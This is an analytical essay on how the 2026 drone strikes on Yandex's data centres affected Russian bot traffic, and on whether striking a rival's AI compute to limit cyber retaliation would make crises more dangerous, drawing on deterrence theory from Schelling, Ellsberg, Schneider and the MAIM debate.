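Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) concluded that search crawling stopped while malicious bots moved to other networks. The company separately examined Yandex's search engine network and its cloud platform network, where customers rent servers. 24 Chasa's *След ударите по „Яндекс“ руските ботове не спрели работа* gives detailed figures.

Nearly all the search network's requests were automated, and Cloudflare had verified 93.6 percent of those automated requests as legitimate. The network supplied about 7 percent of bot requests from Russia. Its disappearance mainly meant that Yandex was indexing fewer web pages.

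The cloud network was smaller, supplying about 2 percent of Russian bot requests, but it was more suspicious because Cloudflare had not verified any of the network's bots as legitimate. During the strikes, requests that looked like scanning fell by 93 percent, and requests testing for flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program that runs many websites, fell by 90 percent. These declines are the closest anyone came to measuring an effect on hacking.

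Cloudflare's best evidence that the traffic moved to other hosts comes from gambling sites, which had been rejecting 99 percent of the requests from Yandex's cloud. Nearly all of these requests went to a single Cloudflare customer. On 8 October they stopped, and at the same time identical requests began arriving from other Russian hosting companies, including Radist and Selectel. The new requests had the same technical fingerprint, unusual page addresses and custom name for the software sending them, so a coincidence is very unlikely.

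Russian bot requests to all gambling accounts rose 1.4 percent over the week, from 167.7 million to 170.1 million. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches* quotes Cloudflare's conclusion that "the automation never stopped running". But the weekly total is weaker evidence than the fingerprints, because ordinary variation could hide the drop in Yandex's traffic. Gambling requests from Yandex's cloud fell from 23.0 million to 18.8 million. Even if none of the missing 4.2 million had moved elsewhere, the Russian total would have dropped by only 2.5 percent.

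Cloudflare infers that the scanners moved too, but the matching fingerprints belong to the gambling traffic. Some scanner operators may have moved, and others may have waited for Yandex to recover or given up.

Some automated traffic from outside Yandex may also have disappeared. Bots made 50.4 percent of requests from Russian internet addresses in the first six days of October and 42.1 percent on the 13th. If both Yandex networks had vanished and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen only to about 48 percent. Businesses across Russia had outages that week, which might explain the rest of the drop. However, Cloudflare's counts may not all classify bots the same way, so this difference is weak evidence.

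Cloudflare looked at automated requests to post, reply and like on one social media platform. Requests from Russian addresses fell by 5.7 percent, which Cloudflare did not consider unusual. It can see only traffic that passes through its own network, and a Russian operator working through a computer in another country would not show up as Russian. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, so it could benefit commercially from a finding that strikes don't stop them.

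### The accounts that did go quiet

The strongest evidence for an effect comes from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), part of the National Security and Defense Council. Its analysts tracked 22,664 messages on Facebook and Telegram from 5,201 accounts that showed signs of being fake. The messages covered 26 topics in Ukrainian public debate between 6 and 12 October. TechRadar's *Russian bot activity plunged 84% after Ukraine hit Yandex data centers* (2026) gives the count for each day except 6 October, which is the total minus the other days' counts.

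| Date | Yandex's data centres | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Working normally | 3,741 |
| 7 October | Working normally | 4,032 |
| 8 October | Sasovo shut down overnight | 660 |
| 9 October | Kaluga partly disabled | 2,231 |
| 10 October | No new strike | 4,585 |
| 11 October | Vladimir shut down overnight | 4,711 |
| 12 October | Sasovo and Vladimir still shut | 2,704 |

Output fell 83.6 percent on 8 October, and active accounts dropped from 1,526 to 258. Two days later the accounts were posting more than before the strike. Compared with the average for 6 and 7 October, they lost about a day and a quarter of normal output, then made up almost a third of that loss on 10 and 11 October. The CCD suggests that the operators had backup capacity or quickly moved to other servers, according to UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers*.

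TechRadar notes that the two dips line up with the two complete shutdowns. The second one fits badly, though. Vladimir went down in the early hours of 11 October, but the accounts had their busiest day of the week that day, and their output fell only on the 12th. The bigger dip also came with the smaller outage, since Yandex's search traffic was down by about a third on 8 October and by 99 percent on the 11th. The CCD's account could still explain the sizes of the dips if the operators happened to rent servers in Sasovo, but that would not explain the delay after Vladimir.

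The CCD did not publish a comparison with ordinary accounts. Many Russian businesses had outages on 8 October, so people running the accounts from Russia may have lost their internet connection or some everyday tool rather than the servers that did the posting. Two days of data before the first strike is also a short baseline. The CCD has an interest in reporting Ukrainian successes, but it was fairly restrained about this one. UNN's *Strikes on Yandex data centers reduced the operation of Kremlin bot networks* (2026) reports the CCD's earlier statement that it had no data showing a significant overall decline. Parts of three propaganda networks aimed at foreign audiences had published about half as much as usual for around 12 hours.

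NV's study used a longer baseline. It sampled 15,000 random messages on each of five topics, from eight social networks, between 13 September and 12 October. Activity on three of the topics fell around the strike days. For example, comments calling for negotiations with Russia fell to about a quarter of their earlier level within two days. However, coordinated sharing of Russian officials' statements did not fall.

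But attention to a fourth topic, demands for Zelensky's resignation, had already fallen by about 90% on 1 October, a week before any strike, so attention to topics like these can collapse without one. NV concluded that there was indirect evidence of a small reduction in bot activity, which seems about right.

### No silence in the West

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined the AfD, Reform UK and pro-Trump MAGA communities that had supposedly gone quiet. TechRadar reports that none lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. AfD-linked accounts posted 40,365 times on 11 October, down 4 percent from a week earlier. Mentions of MAGA on X rose by 25 percent in the eight hours after the Vladimir strike.

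Mother Jones' *Drone strikes didn't take out a Russian bot farm* (2026) reports that a Scandinavian consultancy compared 76 AfD politicians and 136 MAGA accounts on Facebook with their own normal activity and found only everyday variation. Polish state monitors found no significant decrease among known disinformation accounts up to 11 October.

These studies are good evidence against the viral claims, which described whole political movements falling silent. They are weaker evidence against a small loss of fake accounts, because most accounts in these communities belong to real people, and politicians would keep posting even if every bot that replied to them had disappeared. Graphika sells research on online manipulation, but a finding that little happened gives customers no extra reason to buy it.

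People who noticed fewer bots on X may still have been right. Garbage Day's *Ukraine can't bomb all the bad posts away* found that X's help page dated its new checks that users are human to 8 October, the day of the first strike. That week X also said it had deleted more than 13,000 accounts linked to foreign influence operations. Nobody outside the company knows how much difference either measure made.

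Russian propaganda aimed at the West was unlikely to depend on Yandex. UA.News' *Cloudflare found no evidence that Russian influence operations stopped* reports that Olga Belogolova, who used to oversee Meta's policy on influence operations, said such operations are not usually hosted on Yandex. Acento's *Rusia* quotes a French researcher who says two of the largest campaigns rely mostly on infrastructure in Europe or the United States. He thought the strikes could still have disrupted some automated content production.

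### Programs move more easily than data

A customer who rents a server can usually rent another from a different company. If the program and its settings are backed up, moving may take only hours, and the gambling bots seem to have moved even faster. Their operators may already have had accounts with the other hosting companies.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 show the limits of this. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that Iran hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The damage was moderate, but it disrupted services from banking to consumer apps. Amazon told customers to move their data out of the region because it had no timeline for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Yandex bot traffic nearly eliminated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*. Customers with copies elsewhere could restart there,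 but those whose only copy was on a damaged site had to wait to see whether Amazon could recover it.

CSIS also describes an 11 March strike on a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran. The data centre held salary records for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards, and the strike disrupted their pay. Destroying records that an organisation can't quickly replace may do more damage than destroying the computers that process them.

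A cyber unit would be vulnerable in the same way if it kept the only copy of its stolen passwords, network maps or exploits in one building. But these files are mostly small, and a unit that expected an attack could keep copies in several places. Very large collections of stolen documents would be harder to protect.

### Would AI inference move as easily?

The activity that continued after the Yandex strikes needed very little computing power. The 170 million weekly requests to gambling accounts come to about 280 a second, which a few ordinary servers could send. Even if a language model had written all 4,711 messages that the CCD counted on the busiest day, at 1,000 tokens each, one modern accelerator could have generated them in about 13 minutes at the speed measured for Kimi K3.

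Running a large model for thousands of break-ins is different, because the new host needs suitable, unused accelerators. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. Kimi K3's files alone would fill at least 20 A100s, even in the version with the most memory, so an operator could not carry on by renting an ordinary server from Selectel.

Russia has few accelerators to spare. Sberbank, Yandex's main domestic rival in AI, says sanctions on chip imports are the main bottleneck for Russian developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. By one count, Yandex owned three of Russia's six largest supercomputers, and all three were at sites that shut down. If Ukraine had destroyed them, their users would have had to compete for machines already in use. A small cyber unit with government priority could probably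 still have found enough computing power, but a company offering AI to the public might not have.

Inference would still be easier to protect than training. A Yandex executive told Forbes that the company's servers answer users' queries during the day and help train models at night, when traffic is about a tenth as high, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). A company that already switches servers between the two jobs could respond to a strike by pausing training and using the remaining servers for inference.

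The October strikes did not test this. According to The Insider's *«Яндекс» эвакуировал свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки после атак украинских беспилотников*, Yandex said that its supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where it would use them for its services and to train language models. Before that statement, the news site T-invariant had claimed that soot had got into the servers, that cleaning them could take up to six months and that replacing damaged A100s would take years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex has good reason to reassure its customers and investors, and no outsider has confirmed the condition of the machines.

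If Yandex is telling the truth, the accelerators survived the loss of their buildings. But they can't run a model while they are being transported, and Yandex gave no date for restarting them. A few weeks offline might be enough to limit cyber retaliation.

It is unknown whether those weeks affected Russia's state hackers. The studies of the strikes counted web requests and social media posts, not break-ins, and there is no public evidence that Russian intelligence used Yandex's accelerators.

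## Would planning for such a strike make a crisis more dangerous?

The strikes on Iran's cyber headquarters and on Yandex's data centres both took place during wars. A government that wanted to limit cyber retaliation by destroying a rival's AI compute might face the decision earlier, in a crisis, before either side had attacked and when the rival might never attack. The fifth premise of the case for a strike, that the harm avoided exceeds the retaliation provoked, is much harder to satisfy then. Planning for a strike can also do harm before any launch, because a rival that expects to lose its data centres has reasons to act sooner.

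### A break-even condition

Let D be the damage the rival's cyber forces would do if they attacked with everything they had. Let q be the probability of that attack if nobody strikes their compute, and r its probability after a strike. Let f be the share of the damage that the strike prevents, and E the expected harm from any other retaliation it provokes, such as missile attacks. The strike lowers expected harm only if

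r(1 − f)D + E < qD

The left side is the expected harm after a strike, and the right side is the expected harm of waiting. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of attacking if there is no strike, but would certainly retaliate after one, and only through cyberspace. Then q is 0.2, r is 1 and E is 0, so the strike has to prevent more than 80 percent of the damage to reduce expected harm. A strike that prevented half the damage would raise the expected damage from 0.2D to 0.5D, because it would make an attack certain.

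The table gives the share of the damage that a strike must exceed if cyber retaliation is certain afterwards.

| Chance of a cyber attack without a strike | No other retaliation | Other retaliation worth 10% of D | Other retaliation worth 50% of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | Impossible |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | Impossible |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
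| 100% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

These figures would be hard for a strike on compute to meet. A force that already had good access to its targets' networks could deliver its first attacks without AI, and a few hundred surviving accelerators could run a large campaign of break-ins. If a strike prevented only 10 percent of the damage, the striking side would have to be more than 90 percent sure that its rival was about to attack to justify it, even if it faced no other retaliation.

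Retaliation isn't certain, because a rival that has just lost its data centres might back down. If r were 0.5, the strike in the first example would have to prevent more than 60 percent of the damage, instead of more than 80 percent. But r could be as low as 0.2 only if bombing the rival's territory made it no more likely to launch cyber attacks, which is hard to believe.

### Why a war already under way is different

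If the two sides are already fighting and the rival's cyber attack is certain with or without a strike, q and r are both 1, and the condition reduces to

fD > E

The strike is then worthwhile if the damage it prevents exceeds the damage from the extra retaliation, so even a small f may be enough. E is probably smaller too, because it includes only the missiles the rival fires because of the strike, not those it would have fired anyway. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

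In a crisis, E has to include the expected harm from a war that the strike might start. Suppose the strike adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a war that would do 20 times as much harm as the cyber campaign. E then equals D, and no strike can break even, because it can't prevent more harm than the campaign would do, which is D.

The crisis could turn nuclear even if the rival retaliated only with cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the United States struck first and the rival then shut down much of the American power grid, American leaders would have to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

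Waiting may also sacrifice less protection than it seems. Suppose the rival's full cyber attack would do 100 units of damage, 70 in a first wave that relies on stored access and 30 in later waves that rely on AI, and a strike on compute would prevent half of the later damage. The strike would prevent 15 units of damage whether it came before the first wave or straight after it, and waiting avoids starting a war that might never have happened. Striking early would prevent more damage if the first wave also relied heavily on AI, or if the rival would use the delay to move its compute out of reach.

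### Civilian harm

The cyber units may share data centres with hospitals, banks and the public, so the calculation needs another term. If H is the harm to civilians from the strike itself, the condition becomes

r(1 − f)D + E + H < qD

Unlike the other terms, H is nearly certain. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of attacking, then in four cases out of five the strike would cut off hospitals and banks to prevent an attack that would not have happened.

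Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* describes data centers as fragile, and protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. It notes that they support financial systems and communications as well as AI. The strikes on Yandex disrupted railways, banks and online shops within days, and a strike large enough to affect a cyber force would have to hit far more sites than those did.

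A ruthless government might leave harm to the rival's civilians out of its calculation. That would be wrong, and the laws of war forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It would also make the calculation less accurate, because a government whose hospitals have lost their records will face public pressure to retaliate, which raises both r and E. Some of the harm would also fall on foreign customers, including the striker's own companies.

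Delaney suggests that states which accept some risk of sabotage should build AI data centres away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, to reduce both deaths and the risk of escalation. Distance helps less when the harm comes from losing the service, because a bank that keeps its records in a remote data centre still loses them if someone bombs the centre.

### The fear of a first strike

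Cold War strategists disagreed about damage limitation for reasons that apply here. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) summarises the dispute. Once deterrence has failed, attacking the enemy's weapons seems more useful and less immoral than attacking its cities. But many theorists think the ability to attack those weapons makes deterrence more likely to fail, because it weakens the other side's deterrent and gives both sides a reason to move first.

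In a paper for RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear of being attacked first could lead two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot out of fear that the other is about to.

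In Schelling's model, each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack at once, and −0.5 if it waits while the other attacks. Each side has some fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent for each side, both do better by waiting. If it rises above 50 percent for either side, the other should attack first, and since both can work this out, both attack.

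Mutual suspicion did not build up gradually between rational players who knew these chances, though Schelling had expected it to. Either the initial danger was enough to make one side attack, or each side's fear of the other's fear added nothing. Suspicion did build up gradually when Schelling assumed that people shoot out of nervousness, so that each side's alarm directly increases the other's. It could also do so between rational players who relied on warning systems that sometimes give false alarms.

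The break-even condition has a similar threshold. Suppose a strike on compute would prevent 60 percent of the damage, cyber retaliation is certain and there is no other retaliation. The strike is worthwhile only if q, the rival's chance of attacking if it isn't struck, is above 40 percent. If q is 20 percent, the potential striker should wait. But if the rival becomes so afraid of losing its data centres that q rises to 45 percent, a strike makes sense, and the rival's fear turns out to be justified.

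Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, offers a way to measure how close a state is to that point. Ellsberg, then at RAND, called it the critical risk: how likely an enemy attack has to be before a state would rather attack first. If N is the value of no war, F the value of striking first and S the value of being the victim of a first strike, then

critical risk = (N − F) / (N − S)

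For example, a rival might value no war at 0, launching its cyber attack first at −40, and losing its data centres before it can attack at −100. Its critical risk is then 40 percent. If it spreads out its compute so that it values being struck first at −50 instead, its critical risk doubles to 80 percent, and it can wait even when a strike seems much more likely.

Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. They would be useful in an American first strike but easy for Soviet forces to destroy, so they would lower the critical risk on both sides. Ellsberg preferred forces such as missile submarines, which could survive an attack without adding much to America's ability to strike first. A cyber force that depends on a few giant data centres would have the same fault as the missiles in Europe.

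Steps a state takes for its own safety can make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the resulting fears are easier to calm when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Neither condition holds for compute, because a missile can wreck a data centre far more easily than its owner can protect it, and a foothold kept for spying looks much like one kept for sabotage.

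### Power that depends on exposed machines

In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider applies similar reasoning to digital technology in general. She describes a "capability-vulnerability paradox", in which networks and sensors make armed forces much more effective but also give an enemy something valuable to attack. For example, a digital upgrade to the SA-3 air defence missile raises its advertised chance of destroying a target from 50 percent to between 72 and 99 percent. But the upgraded radar also connects to networks that an enemy can attack, and crews who train only on the automated system may lose the skill to notice and override a deception.

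The paradox gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker side may have no chance of winning unless it cripples the stronger side's networks at the start. The stronger side knows this, and may attack first to destroy the weapons the weaker side would use. Schneider compares digital networks with oil, which made modern armed forces powerful but dependent on their supply. An American oil embargo that threatened to immobilise Japan's navy strongly influenced Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

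Schneider considers a force most stable when it benefits from digital technology but can still fight without it. In 2016, few if any states had become fully dependent on it. In *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* (2019), Schneider adds that greater centralisation and dependence on data could push states towards instability. A cyber force that could work only through a few large data centres would have both problems.

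This is a problem for the case for a strike, whose first four premises describe a rival whose cyber force can't work without large, exposed data centres that it can't replace. A strike could achieve a lot against such a rival, but the rival would also have strong reason to use its cyber force before losing it. A rival that doesn't fit the description could wait, but a strike would achieve little against it.

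An attack on data centres could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) warns that states are consolidating intelligence about nuclear threats in large database centres that also serve conventional forces. A state that attacks one of these centres to slow down hackers might damage a system that warns of nuclear attack. According to *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, a conventional strike on military infrastructure may also at first look just like preparation for a nuclear first strike.

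Cyber operations rarely make crises more violent, according to the studies of past cases, war games and survey experiments reviewed in Schneider's 2026 article. Possible reasons include their limited physical effects and the weaker emotions they arouse. This suggests that disrupting a data centre by hacking is less likely to escalate a crisis than bombing it. The evidence gives little reassurance about missile strikes, which destroy buildings and may kill the people inside.

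### Threats that a state can't show

Deterrence works best when each side can see what the other could do. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear weapons suit deterrence because they are nearly impossible to defend against, so a state can show them off without weakening them much. By contrast, a cyber threat detailed enough to be convincing also shows the target what to repair, so Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are better suited for "winning than warning". Stuxnet, for example, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

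A government deciding whether to strike a rival's compute can't know how much damage the rival could do in retaliation. The rival may have implants in hundreds of power companies or in none, and it can't prove that it has them without losing them. As Bahrami and colleagues point out, the US Department of Defense conceded in 2023 that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own. The striker could easily underestimate the retaliation, while the rival, knowing what it has, could assume that nobody would dare to attack.

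A state can reveal some threats to compute more easily than others. It can announce that its missiles could hit a particular data centre, because the building can't move. But if it has found the small, hidden clusters that a cyber unit would use in wartime, it has to keep that secret, or the rival will move them. It also has to keep quiet about any implants it has planted in the rival's data centres.

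Gartzke and Lindsay examine what happens when one side secretly breaks into the other's nuclear command systems. If the victim doesn't notice, both sides may stand firm in a crisis because each expects to prevail. If the victim notices but can't repair the damage, it may back down, or it may use its weapons while it still can. If it does repair the damage, it still learns something about its opponent's intentions, and relations get worse. Implants in a rival's data centres could produce each of these reactions, though the stakes would be lower.

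CANOPY WING was an alleged American Cold War programme for disrupting Soviet military communications. Disabling the networks alone would have achieved little, because the Soviet Union would have recovered and expected an attack. The plan made sense only together with a strike on Soviet nuclear forces while the disruption lasted. An outage of AI compute would also be temporary, so a rival that lost its data centres might reasonably assume that a larger attack was coming and respond to that rather than to the outage.

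### How the rival would adapt

A rival that took the threat seriously could **use its cyber weapons early**. If it shut down ports and power stations at the first sign of war, a later strike on its compute could not undo the damage. This is the most dangerous adaptation because it raises q, which makes an earlier strike look more attractive. Early use may be unnecessary, since the rival could still use its implants after losing every data centre. But leaders in a crisis may not be well informed about their own cyber forces, and they may worry that the enemy is about to find the implants.

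The rival could also **delegate authority** so that cyber units cut off by a strike could retaliate without orders. Iran's loose control over its units probably helped them keep operating in 2026. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, which can discourage a strike if the attacker knows about it. The rival can announce a standing order without making it less effective, which is not true of an implant.

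The drawback is a greater risk of accidents. Data centres lose power and networks fail for ordinary reasons, and a unit with orders to retaliate might mistake an outage for an attack. If the chance of such a mistake were 1 percent each month, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 45 percent. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar trade-off in letting AI launch nuclear weapons. This could deter an attacker by making retaliation more reliable, but it could also start a war by accident. The nuclear powers have so far agreed that the risk isn't worth taking. Governments may be more willing to delegate a cyber attack because it is far less destructive.

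**Storing more access** would weaken the incentive to strike because the rival could carry out more of its retaliation without AI. But the rival would have to break into more foreign networks in peacetime, and the victims would find some of the intrusions. They couldn't easily tell whether the intruder was preparing to retaliate or to attack first. The hidden access would also increase D, so any war would do more damage.

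Dispersing compute comes closest to Ellsberg's submarines. Several hundred accelerators in different places would give a cyber unit enough inference for a large campaign after a strike, without making the unit much more dangerous before one. But Schneider's 2026 article finds that dispersed networks are less efficient and more expensive, and that complexity can raise the risk of accidents when different missions share a network. Hiding servers in universities and hospitals would also put more civilians in danger.

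Spreading out compute is safer in peacetime than in a crisis. In peacetime, it removes a target before a rival is tempted to hit it. If a government starts moving its accelerators during a crisis, the rival may think it is about to lose its last chance to strike. Schelling wrote, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026), that the steps by which a country got ready for war in 1914 were the same as those by which it would start one. Moving compute is far less threatening than mobilising an army, but a rival could also see it as a step towards war.

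The rival could also keep enough skilled people to work without AI, which is the kind of fallback Schneider recommends.

| Adaptation | Incentive to strike compute | Danger of war |
|---|---|---|
| Using cyber weapons early | Higher until the attacks begin | Much higher |
| Delegating authority | Lower if the striker knows | Higher, mainly through accidents |
| Storing more access | Lower | Higher if victims find it |
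| Dispersing compute in peacetime | Lower | Lower |
| Dispersing compute in a crisis | Higher until the move is complete | Higher |
| Keeping people who can work without AI | Lower | Lower |

In Schelling's model, a player can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to surprise the other, or even by paying to improve the other's warning system, because this removes the other's reason to attack first. By the same logic, a state that is considering a strike but mainly fears a hasty cyber attack by its rival might be better off if the rival's compute were harder to destroy.

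### Does the defence of AI sabotage apply here?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and the dispute over it raises many of the same questions. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat may not be credible because the victim can deter the sabotage. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could reinforce that fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation, and could also harden its data centres and hide the state of its projects. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended.

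Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which depends on hitting back after an attack. MAIM "doesn’t depend on retaliation", because a state would sabotage a dangerous project before it was complete, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that their proposals would reduce that danger. States would explain which activities they considered intolerable and begin with mild interference, giving a rival time to stop.

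That reply is somewhat persuasive for MAIM, though the victim's response remains a problem. A state that believes a rival's superintelligence would end its independence may accept heavy retaliation to prevent it. The harm on the right-hand side of the break-even condition would then be far larger than any harm a cyber campaign could cause.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of strikes to limit cyber retaliation. Supporters of such a strike can't ignore the risk of retaliation, because reducing it is the strike's purpose. Gradual warnings would defeat that purpose by giving the rival time to move its compute and use its implants. And while a state that fears sabotage under MAIM can protect itself by not building superintelligence, one that fears a strike on its cyber force has no comparable option, because it can promise not to launch cyber attacks but can't prove that it has removed its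 implants.

### Could exposed data centres keep the peace?

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that both sides are safer if their AI projects remain visible and vulnerable to each other. They think an opaque race between heavily protected projects would invite panic. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might even agree to keep their compute centralised so that it stays vulnerable.

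The threat of retaliation could restrain strikes on compute. If each side can destroy the other's data centres, neither can attack without risking its own. Axios writes that data centres can be "held hostage". Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the energy company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in data centres has a strong reason not to start an exchange of strikes on them.

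When both sides' data centres are exposed to attack, fear of retaliation restrains them only if the victim could still hit back after losing its own. If data centres are mainly economic assets, the victim could still retaliate with missiles and drones. But if its means of retaliation also depend on the data centres, destroying them would weaken its response, which makes striking first more tempting. Today's leading cyber forces don't seem to need very large data centres, so for now mutual exposure probably discourages strikes more than it encourages them.

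A state could keep that balance even if its cyber units came to rely on AI. It could disperse the few hundred accelerators those units need and leave its large commercial sites where they are. Bombing those sites would then do little to protect the rival, but each side would still have its own commercial sites to lose.

Mutual exposure restrains a state less if it has few data centres of its own. Iran had much less to lose in this way than the Gulf states and American companies whose buildings it attacked. Mutual exposure is also an unreliable restraint once a war has begun. Russia and Ukraine both had exposed data centres in the autumn of 2026, and each attacked the other's within three weeks.
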